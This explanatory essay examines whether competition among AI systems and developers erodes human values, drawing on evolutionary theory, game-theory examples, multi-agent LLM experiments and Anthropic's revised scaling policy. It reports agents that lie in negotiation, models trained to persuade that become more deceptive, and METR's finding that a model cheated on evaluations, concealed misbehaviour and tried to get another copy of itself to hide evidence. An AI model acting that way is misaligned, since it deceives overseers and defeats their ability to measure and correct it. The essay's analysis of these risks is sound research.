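Shulman's settlers also have to keep their stars after they reach them. If the Locusts can return and take the stars, settlers who stop racing and start building homes will lose everything to Locusts who never stop. Christiano thought the most obvious ways for competition over saving to do harm were insecure property in space and wars between groups that save at different rates.

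If defence takes few resources, the Locusts do little damage. Shulman pointed out that stars are very far apart, which makes attacks difficult. He conceded that the need for defence might interfere with extremely slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers can do more with the same energy. But the settlers could use their resources quickly instead. He thought that an even split without waste could be half as good as having the whole universe.

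This depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the settlers and the Locusts each hold half the galaxies, and the Locusts put all their resources into weapons. If the settlers can stop them with a tenth as many resources, they keep 90% of their half, or 45% of the total, for whatever they value. If they need half as many, they keep 25% of the total. If they need as many as the Locusts use, they keep nothing.

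Carlsmith is not confident that defence has the advantage in space, though he says people often tell him they are. No one has fought a war between stars. An arms race would also be lopsided in a way that the strategy-stealing assumption leaves out, because the Locusts would enjoy turning galaxies into weapons and the settlers would regret it.

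## Could competition preserve or produce things people value?

Shulman's settlers and Carlsmith's locusts enter their race with their values already fixed. But the settlers' concern for happy people emerged from a history that was mostly competition. Our ancestors starved, fought and multiplied up to the limits of their food supply, and their descendants still have friendship, jokes and a dislike of cheats. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a keynote talk on this point in December 2025, at a workshop in San Diego on life after AI can match people at most intellectual work. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025), listed his talk as "When does competition lead to recognisable values?"

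Alexander claimed that intense competition makes people trade away everything they value. Millidge replied that if Malthusian competition could produce creatures like us, something must be wrong with Alexander's model.

Hanson had already replied more broadly to Alexander in *Earth: A Status Report*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. Competition has governed animals with brains for at least half a billion years, and he thinks their lives have been worth living on average. He expects values to keep changing. If our descendants get so used to text that they stop talking aloud, music might become a niche taste. He doesn't think that would be terrible, because they would enjoy other arts.

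Nobody can easily check whether the average animal's life has been worth living. Past competitors were also animals that had to raise young and could not buy parts for their minds, whereas Alexander and Bostrom worry about competitors without those limits. So the record shows that competition and value can exist together, but we don't know which features of the competition allowed it.

### Where kindness came from

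Millidge traces human values to problem that competing animals had to solve. Affection is useful because an animal with friends gets help when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead a young animal to try things and learn what it otherwise wouldn't. Anger makes people punish cheats even when doing so is inconvenient, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Other mammals have versions of these drives, so he doubts that they are unique to humans.

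Societies then add values they teach in words, such as duty, charity and justice. Millidge's favourite example is liberalism, which let people who disagreed about religion trade and work together. Liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. AI systems would also gain from working together, so he thinks they might arrive at similar ideas independently.

Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, the spare resources that let a competitor do something other than compete. Alexander thinks slack protects values, while Millidge thinks it mostly lets them drift at random, seldom toward anything people would like.

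One commenter on the talk thought that Millidge expected too much convergence. Evolution could have used many different ways to get a clever, tool-using animal to raise its children, and the animal's social instincts might have differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's, though both legs are good for walking. Similarly, a society of AI systems might have something that serves the same function as affection but that no human would recognize as affection.

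### Why the fittest type does not take everything

Alexander fears that competition leaves only one kind of agent, which does nothing except compete. Millidge offered plankton as a counterexample. They drift in water that is much the same everywhere and compete for light and nutrients, yet no single species has replaced the rest. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* puts the number of species in the sunlit ocean at more than 150,000, counting only those whose cells have a nucleus. Under the standard theory, there can be no more species than resources to compete for once populations have stabilized.

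Biologists call this the paradox of the plankton. *Dynamic metabolic adaptation can promote species coexistence in competitive microbial communities* lists several proposed explanations, including predators, toxins, species that feed on one another's waste, and conditions that keep changing. Behrenfeld, O'Malley and colleagues (2021) argue in *Phytoplankton biodiversity and the inverted paradox* that the cells float so far apart that they hardly compete for nutrients, and that the real puzzle is why there are so few species. If they are right, plankton are a poor example of what harsh competition does.

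Millidge gave other reasons why no single winner emerges. Extra size or speed brings diminishing gains, an animal that spends energy on one ability has less for the others, and each new species creates openings for more. He put most weight on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) defines the negative form as selection in which each member of a type does worse as the type becomes more common. Rare types can then recover before common ones drive them out.

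Suppose traders meet in random pairs. Two honest traders earn 4 each. When a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat earns 6 and the honest trader earns 1. Two cheats ruin the deal and earn nothing. If p is the share of cheats, a cheat earns 6(1 − p) on average and an honest trader earns 4(1 − p) + p.

| Share of cheats | Average earnings of a cheat | Average earnings of an honest trader |
|---|---|---|
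| 10% | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

If those who earn more multiply faster, cheats spread until they make up two-thirds of the market and then stop. Honesty survives permanently, as Millidge hoped, but everyone earns 2, half of what they would earn if nobody cheated.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If two cheats who meet earn 2 each instead of nothing, a cheat does better than an honest trader however common cheating is, and honesty dies out. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes something similar in an experiment on a virus that infects bacteria. A cheating strain did better than the original while it was rare, but average fitness fell once it had taken over.

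Researchers have found good evidence in particular cases that a type does better when it is rare. *A Mutational Hotspot and Strong Selection Contribute to the Order of Mutations* reports this advantage in gut bacteria, for a mutation that affects how they handle sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. But Brisson (2018), in *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding*, warns that biologists commonly misinterpret this kind of selection, so variety in nature is weak evidence that it is occurring.

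Variety also isn't the same as value, as Millidge partly conceded when he said that plankton presumably have no values. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the nutrient-poor tropical ocean, has only about 1,700 genes in some strains, according to *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*. The Black Queen hypothesis explains such gene loss by proposing that when neighbours already remove a poison from the water, a cell saves energy by losing its own genes for removing it. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* notes that this is an advantage only while enough neighbours still remove the poison, so some cells always keep the ability.

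Bostrom's uploads, who rent arithmetic and language instead of keeping their own, are in a similar position. Some module will always supply arithmetic, because the others need it. Consciousness would be protected in the same way only if conscious modules did something for the others that unconscious ones couldn't do more cheaply. The microbes are not cooperating in the usual sense. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* calls the useful ones "passive helpers", since they help their neighbours only by leaking substances the neighbours can use.

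### What cooperation needs

Honest traders can prevail in the harsher version of the market, where two cheats earn 2 each, if traders meet more than once. Suppose each pair deals ten times, and honest traders remember who has cheated them. They deal fairly until a partner cheats them, then cheat that partner in return. Two honest traders earn 40 each over the ten deals. A cheat who meets an honest trader earns 6 on the first deal and 2 on each of the other nine, or 24 in total, while the honest trader earns 19. Two cheats earn 20 each. Honest traders therefore earn more on average than cheats whenever they make up more than 1/17 of the market, about 6%, and they go on to take it over.

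Millidge named six conditions under which he would expect values like ours to evolve, and gave reasons why AI systems might not meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | What may differ among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can restrain any one member | A few systems may be far stronger than the rest |
| Dealings that benefit both sides | Cooperation has something to offer | Systems with one goal each may have little to trade |
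| Cheating is possible but preventable | Many values exist to deter it | Systems may read one another's thoughts, so few could cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Past conduct affects future deals | Better memories and longer lives should help |
| Good communication | Large groups can make agreements | Systems may pass thoughts to one another directly |
| Limited computation | Rules of thumb are cheaper than judging each case | Systems may work out exactly when cheating pays |

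Unequal power does less damage than it might seem. A system with 30% of all the power can beat any one of seven rivals that have 10% each, but it loses if they unite. Millidge stressed that a system can be stronger than any one rival without being stronger than all of them together, and thought that most of the politics among AI systems would happen in that situation.

Merging is harder to fit into Millidge's account, because the theory of cooperation assumes separate agents. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send out generals who might try to take his throne. An AI system could send a copy of itself, as Shulman's superorganisms would, and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge imagined minds joining into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined into animals. Parts that started reproducing for themselves would be the equivalent of cancer. He admitted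 that everything might end up in one such mind, with no rivals left to keep it in check.

He hoped that a mind of this kind would need broadly attractive values, because nobody who dislikes paperclips would join a paperclip maker. A commenter pointed out that joining doesn't require agreement. A system that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paperclips, and the merged system could give staples a weight of 1%. Both might prefer this to staying apart. The merged values would then reflect each member's bargaining power, so people with little power would have little influence on them.

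An agent that can calculate exactly when to cheat has less reason to follow moral rules. Millidge thinks that "thou shalt not steal" is a short summary of a long calculation, since thieves usually suffer for it in the end. In the market with ten deals, a trader who follows the rule earns 40 with an honest partner, while one who knows that the tenth deal is the last can cheat in that deal and earn 42. An equally clever partner will cheat in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal until no cooperation is left. Systems that live indefinitely may have no last deal, so cheating might never be their best choice. Millidge thought there would in that case be something like a civilization, but without values as moral philosophers understand them.

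Rules of thumb may last longer than this suggests. Millidge, commenting as beren, has argued that planning far ahead takes a lot of computation, so most AI systems won't do it unless they need to. He expects powerful systems to combine explicit search with quick learned judgements, as the Go program AlphaGo does. In such a system, rules of thumb would still guide everyday dealings, but calculation would take over when the stakes were high, which is also when people most need others to keep their word.

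### Keeping the behaviour and losing the motive

The strongest objection in the comments is that people drop rules of thumb as soon as the rules stop being useful, and that this takes no great intelligence. Someone may have walked the same way for decades without thinking about it, but if you put her in high heels, she will immediately learn to walk differently. The commenter thought that agents would drop a habit of cooperating in the same way. If betraying an ally became advantageous, an agent that works out each decision from scratch would do it at once, and one with the habit would take slightly longer.

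A friend is different because she cares about you for your own sake. The commenter cares whether friendship survives, but not whether the other kinds of cooperation do. Another commenter added that Millidge may have the order of events wrong for humans. In his account, competition produces cooperation, which then produces values such as friendship, but people may have cooperated because they already cared about their friends.

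Suppose two AI managers run neighbouring companies and have helped each other for twenty years. One is fond of its partner and the other only calculates. They behave identically until one company is about to fail and can never return a favour. The fond manager would send its failing partner money, and the calculating one would not. Competition therefore favours the calculating manager, but only in situations like this.

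Competition could still preserve a motive such as affection if others can see it beforehand. A company choosing a partner would prefer one that will still help when helping no longer pays, so managers with visible affection might get better deals in ordinary years. The mind-reading that Millidge thought would make many values unnecessary could therefore preserve some of them. But a contract that both sides can enforce offers the same reassurance without affection, so affection has an advantage only where contracts cannot cover what might happen.

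Even if AI systems became genuinely attached to each other, they might leave people out. One commenter compared such systems to companies. He is glad that companies have reputations and make agreements, because this helps people coordinate, but he thinks a world containing only companies would be dead. Another argued that no natural force, including slack and competition, reliably produces goodness. Someone who appears to be Millidge mostly agreed, claiming only that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, and that cooperation may be a common outcome without including humans. Another commenter objected that this goodness arose among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging.

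### Art as proof of quality

Bostrom had considered a different way for enjoyable things to survive in his 2004 paper. A peacock's tail is useful because it is a burden. Only a healthy bird can bear one, so peahens can use it to judge a male's health. Dancing, poetry and parties may work in the same way, and countries show off with roads and Moon landings. If future minds also need to prove their quality, perhaps some will do it by being funny or playing music.

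He gave three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves don't need to. There may also be easier ways for minds to prove their abilities. A bank considering a loan already looks at your accounts, not your Rolex, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Finally, a display can use a lot of resources without being any good. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Bostrom wrote that future signals might resemble the nightingale's song or "the toad's monosyllabic croak".

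The second reason seems the most damaging, because it applies even where minds still compete for partners. An auditor can measure skill, memory and wealth, so a song would be worth making only to prove something the auditor couldn't measure, or to please a listener. Art is safer when it is made to please, because as long as someone with money likes music, musicians who please her will do better than musicians who don't, even if their music proves nothing about them.

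### When competition would favour something good

Millidge's conditions make cooperation likely, but competition would favour something people recognize as good only if three other conditions also held. Conscious minds would have to do some work better, or with fewer resources, than unconscious ones. Agents would have to gain from having partners who really care about them, because others can tell real care from pretence and no contract can replace it. And people would need either something to offer, such as property or votes, or AI systems that care about them from the start.

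These conditions are much more plausible in the early years of an AI economy, while people still own most of it and choose which systems to run, than in a mature one where minds can merge, audit one another and calculate the value of every promise. They held among humans for a very long time, mainly because nobody could copy a mind or look inside one.

The starting share of honest traders also matters. When each pair deals ten times, honest traders take over if they begin above 6% of the market, and below that the cheats drive them out. Honest traders need a third of the market if each pair deals only three times, and about half of one percent if each pair deals a hundred times. Millidge's preliminary advice was to make as many AI systems as possible share human values, even if imperfectly and in different ways, so that those systems would have reason to unite against the few that don't.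 He also wanted people to connect their brains to AI systems so that people could take part in whatever society the systems formed.

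## What do present AI systems and companies show about each route?

Experiments can partly show how honest AI agents would be in a market, and researchers have begun running them on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Some put many copies of a model into a small artificial market. Others train a model to please an audience, then check whether it still tells the truth. The companies that make these models also compete with one another, and one has said publicly how competition changed its promises.

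### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers makes it less honest. They had two small models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models wrote two versions of each text. Another model played twenty people with different life stories, who each chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what each person would say about the two versions.

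Training made the models slightly more persuasive. At best, a trained model's text beat the untrained model's text in 56% of comparisons for sales, 55% for elections and 58% for social media, where 50% would mean no improvement. A third model checked the texts for false product claims, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. In nine cases out of ten, the problem became more common after training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone when the product description gave no material. One post about a bombing changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

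The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which sounds worse than the underlying numbers. The Llama model beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points, and false claims rose by 5.7% in that training run. The 14% is a relative increase from a different run, in which false claims appeared in 2.28% of pitches before training and 2.60% afterwards, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. The election figures in the abstract also combine results from two models.

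The largest effect, which is harder to dismiss, was in the Qwen model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. But the same training reduced disinformation in the Llama model's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood, populist rhetoric and false product claims rose again, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

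Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product text in 520 of 925 comparisons, close to the margin among simulated shoppers, so the gain in persuasion carries over to people. The finding about harm depends on the checking model, and human reviewers compared its labels with their own on only twenty texts for each type of problem. That is too few to show whether it wrongly flags two or three honest pitches in every hundred, which would be enough to account for most of the false claims it found.

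El and Zou present their results as an effect of market competition, yet the two competing texts came from the same model. A monopolist that trained a model on its customers' choices would get the same result. Competition matters earlier, when it gives a company a reason to train its model this way. The experiment therefore belongs mostly to the second route. The audience's approval is a proxy for an accurate pitch, and the training raised approval partly at the expense of accuracy. The resulting model suited a seller who wanted sales at any price, but it was an unfaithful agent for one who told it to be truthful and meant it.

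### Haggling and bidding

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found a similar link between success and deception among AI agents that bargain with each other when each side knows something the other doesn't. The agents that earned more also deceived more. This held among models from several companies, and among agents trained to maximize their own earnings with no extra reward for deceiving. The trained agents' language stayed bland, but they came to make offers that the other side should have rejected. Training both sides together reduced the total value. More hopefully, an ordinary language model could spot the deception when asked to.

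*PieArena* (2026) analyzed 3,270 negotiations between language models. One extra lie per message was associated with getting about 3.2 percentage points more of the available value, while the side with the better reputation tended to get less. A typical gap between the two sides in either lying or reputation was associated with a difference of a little under two points. These are correlations, and they cover only how the two sides divided the value in deals they reached. An honest agent might get less from each deal but earn more overall if its reputation brought it more deals, as happened for the honest traders who met the same partners repeatedly.

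In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents competing for contracts review each session and rewrite their own instructions before bidding again. In each of the fifty bidding scenarios, every bidder has a private list of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. One model acts as the client and chooses a winner from what the bidders say. Another, which can see the private lists, counts false claims. When the instructions allowed deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it also made more false claims.

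Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that because each agent revised its instructions only once and no strategy spread from one agent to another. Deception was also common before any revision. With no mention of deception in their instructions, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. Lying more didn't always help, either. In one pairing over several rounds, instructions that allowed deception produced more false claims, but the win rate was 66%, compared with 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception.

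### Agents that can go bankrupt

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came closer to natural selection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each round, twenty agents answer the same question, which involves multiplying five-digit numbers. All of them run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each question. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

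In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 for every token it writes (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent whose balance falls below zero drops out, and its replacement gets an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The model that writes the altered copy isn't told which market it is for, and the agents are never told the payment rule or whether they answered correctly. In a comparison version without money, two random agents dropped out each round and random survivors supplied the new instructions.

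| Market | Correct answers, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

An average agent in the token market at first earned 100 and paid 309 each round, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens would last until the seventeenth. By the end, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from one of the original twenty.

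Accuracy collapsed even though accuracy itself had no price. The model gets hard sums right by writing out the steps, and writing them out costs money. Biologists would call accuracy and length correlated traits, because selection that changes one also changes the other. The random changes to the instructions don't explain the collapse. In the version without money, agents became wordier and more accurate, though with only ten runs that rise might be chance.

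Each agent followed its instructions, yet the market still removed something people would want from an arithmetic service, much as the furniture makers lost August. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that real customers who checked the answers would stop paying for them, so the result applies best to work that is hard to check. More encouragingly, the first market shows that selection can greatly improve accuracy when customers notice mistakes.

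Only the instructions passed from one agent to the next, while the underlying model stayed the same, so the experiment does not show selection changing what agents want for its own sake. It ran for 25 rounds with one model and one kind of task, after the researchers adjusted some settings in a trial run. The agents never traded or spoke with one another, so competition could not reward cheating, alliances or kindness.

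### Copying whoever earns more

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection on something closer to values. In their simulation, 512 people each choose a model for their AI assistant and give it a selfish or collective attitude. The model describes a strategy in words, then turns it into a program that plays a game in a group. After each of the 2,000 generations, people tend to copy the model and attitude of someone who earned more.

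In one of the games, every player has one unit of money to keep or put into a shared fund. The fund doubles, and everyone receives an equal share. If everyone contributes, each player finishes a round with 2 units instead of 1. But a player gets back only half of her own contribution in a group of four, and about 3% in a group of 64. Another game asks players to pay towards preventing a disaster, and a third lets them take from a shared resource that can run out.

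The table shows the share of people still using the collective attitude at the end, and the group's total on a scale from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: group result | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: group result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
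| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only cooperative assistants. Those groups earn a lot, and other people copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperative assistants, and its selfish members profit from the others until few cooperators are left.

Every assistant in this simulation follows the attitude its user picked, so more obedient AI would not help. Everyone in the shared fund would also prefer the result of full cooperation, which makes it a trap in Carlsmith's sense. But the design makes cooperation difficult, because the players are anonymous and can't talk or punish anyone. The simulation therefore leaves out reputation and communication, two of the conditions that Millidge thought had produced human values. The experiment does show that strategies written by three current models don't overcome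 this difficulty.

The simulated people also care only about what they earn, so they never stay with an assistant out of loyalty or refuse to switch to a selfish one on principle. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. A person who switches to a selfish assistant because it earns her more may still want exactly what she wanted before. The population's instructions changed over thousands of generations, but the experiment could not represent a change in what anyone ultimately cares about.

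Selfishness isn't always better, even for those who practise it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of simple simulated agents shared a stock of fish. Altruistic groups lasted longest when conditions were harsh, and mixed groups did better when fish were plentiful. But groups of smaller language models often lasted longer when instructed to be selfish, and the altruistic groups sometimes caught so few fish that they starved. These results compare whole groups, and an altruistic group that outlasts a selfish one might still be easy for a single selfish member to exploit.

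### Scores that a model can earn by cheating

The evidence about proxies in a leading commercial model is more direct. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what advanced AI systems can do, reported its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

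METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
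| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success overrates the model if it couldn't have. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A few long tasks can move the estimate a great deal, so the spread between 11 and 270 hours doesn't measure how often the model cheats. METR judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

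Passing a test is a proxy for finishing the work, but this model cheated so much that experienced testers could not tell how capable it was. No rival took part in the tests, and a monopolist's model could have cheated just as much. The tests can't show what competition between developers contributed to the model's training.

Some of the cheating might come from misunderstanding. METR thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, and by Christiano's definition a system that misreads the rules is still trying to do what people want. But METR says the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

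METR found this partly reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had caught it and told METR about it, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it. METR says outsiders can't tell which has happened without deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

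METR's report supports the first part of Christiano's story, in which systems pursue a measure of the goal instead of the goal itself. It offers much less support for the second part, in which systems seek power. A model can cheat on a coding test without wanting power, and METR focused on the model's abilities rather than its motives.

### A company that changed its promise

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives competition as the reason for withdrawing a safety promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had divided AI capabilities into levels and promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

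The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

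Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list unilaterally. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparably capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It will then wait until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better protection, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay. The contents list of the July version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

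The second promise may be hard to trigger because it requires evidence about everyone. Suppose Anthropic has five serious competitors, and each has an 80% chance of showing that its models are safe. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only about a third. And if every company made the same promise, each could be waiting for the others to go first.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He thinks the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation, "competitive pressures", leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. Anthropic also says that competitors were the reason. That is some evidence, but a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for any other reason would have the same incentive to mention its rivals. The change to the promise also doesn't establish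 that Anthropic's actual protections became weaker.

Still, this case is closer to the furniture makers' than any of the experiments are. Anthropic has changed its commitments but not its stated values, since it still recommends to the whole industry much of what it no longer promises to do alone. Nothing so far suggests that anyone there stopped wanting the old arrangement; if someone had, the case would be a contest rather than a trap.

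### A model of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the same pressure. In this model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

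They also find that above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose by it. In a simplified example, the winner gets a prize worth 100 unless its system causes a catastrophe, which has a 30% chance of happening and in which every company loses 60. With three equally matched companies, each expects 0.7 × 100/3 − 0.3 × 60, or about 5. With ten, each expects 7 − 18, or −11. If all ten stopped, each would get 0. But a company that drops out alone still suffers the catastrophe if one happens and expects −18, so it does better to stay in. In the full model the danger also rises with the number of companies, which makes matters worse.

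The companies in this model dislike catastrophe as much as anyone else does, but competition pushes them to risk it, so they would all gain from an enforceable agreement. Competition is only half of the cause. If anyone could make AGI safe without slowing down, the race would do little harm, as Shulman and Christiano would expect. The model contains no data, and its result depends on safety and speed drawing on the same resources, but some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also makes the system sell better.

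According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school's account of the paper, the model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. Anthropic expects rivals to keep going and take the lead. Which prediction is right depends on whether rivals believe the commitment, and on whether a slower competitor makes them relax or makes them think they can win. Anthropic's old pledge was roughly this kind of commitment, but it never forced the company to stop while others continued, so it tested neither prediction.

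Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more money per company always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more dangerous when there are many companies and less dangerous when there are few. A cautious public project could also reduce the danger, because private companies might respond by becoming more careful.

Some AI leaders have asked for regulation while investing billions in the race. In the model this is consistent, even if it may look hypocritical, because a rule that binds every company hurts each one much less than holding back alone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls therefore need not be purely public-spirited. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. Their claims of being trapped could be sincere, convenient or both, and a binding rule on all of them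 would test those claims better than another statement would.

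## How did the distinction shape research on structural risk?

A company in Bueno de Mesquita's model cannot end the race by behaving better, because the others would keep racing. Eight years earlier, the political scientist Allan Dafoe had put problems of this kind on the agenda of AI governance, a new field that studies how laws, norms and institutions shape the building and use of AI. His *AI Governance* (2018) lists four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: lasting totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems whose aims don't match human values, and "systematic value erosion from competition".

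Dafoe listed value erosion separately from misaligned AI and wrote that it could happen even if people escaped the other three dangers on his list. He described each actor as repeatedly having to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what will keep it rich and powerful. He also thought the two routes were connected, because misaligned AI was much more likely if companies and countries were racing and had little time for safety work.

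### Railways, brakes and a third kind of risk

Six months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) complained in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts classed AI risks only as misuse, where somebody uses a system unethically, or accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both labels draw attention to the last person or machine to act before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted researchers to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, which they called the structural perspective.

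In 1914, European armies relied on rail timetables that interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, this helped turn defensive fears into a continental war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration of structural risk than as evidence that such risks are common.

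AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find a rival's missiles and submarines, the rival might fire first in a crisis because it feared losing them. AI would then have made war more likely even if no weapon in that war used it.

The circumstances in which a technology is built can also shape it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a jerky ride would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut their project. Better engineers might have helped, but so would a company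 where engineers could build a cautious car without risking their jobs.

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test, a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about the same. The test for value erosion instead asks what would happen if *every* agent did what its principal wanted. Suppose ten banks use AI systems that hide bad loans, and the hidden losses are about to bring down the financial system. Repairing one bank's AI would hardly reduce the danger, so the risk is structural by the first test. But repairing all ten would remove it, so it is also a case of misalignment. Structural risk therefore includes some cases of misalignment as well as value erosion.

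### From safety to everything else people value

Dafoe (2020) joined the two lines of thought in his essay *AI Governance*. He began with the familiar worry that companies in a race will cut corners on safety, then pointed out that competitors have the same reason to give up anything else people value. His present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. He thought that in the long run, the countries, companies or AI systems that spread might be ones that lock in bad values.

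He credited the idea to Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution, Christiano's "greedy patterns" and Hanson's upload society. This is good evidence that the older writing on competition influenced AI governance research. But the list mixes the two routes. Christiano was writing about AI systems that seek influence against their makers' wishes, while Bostrom and Hanson described competition that could lead to a bad future even if no AI disobeyed its makers.

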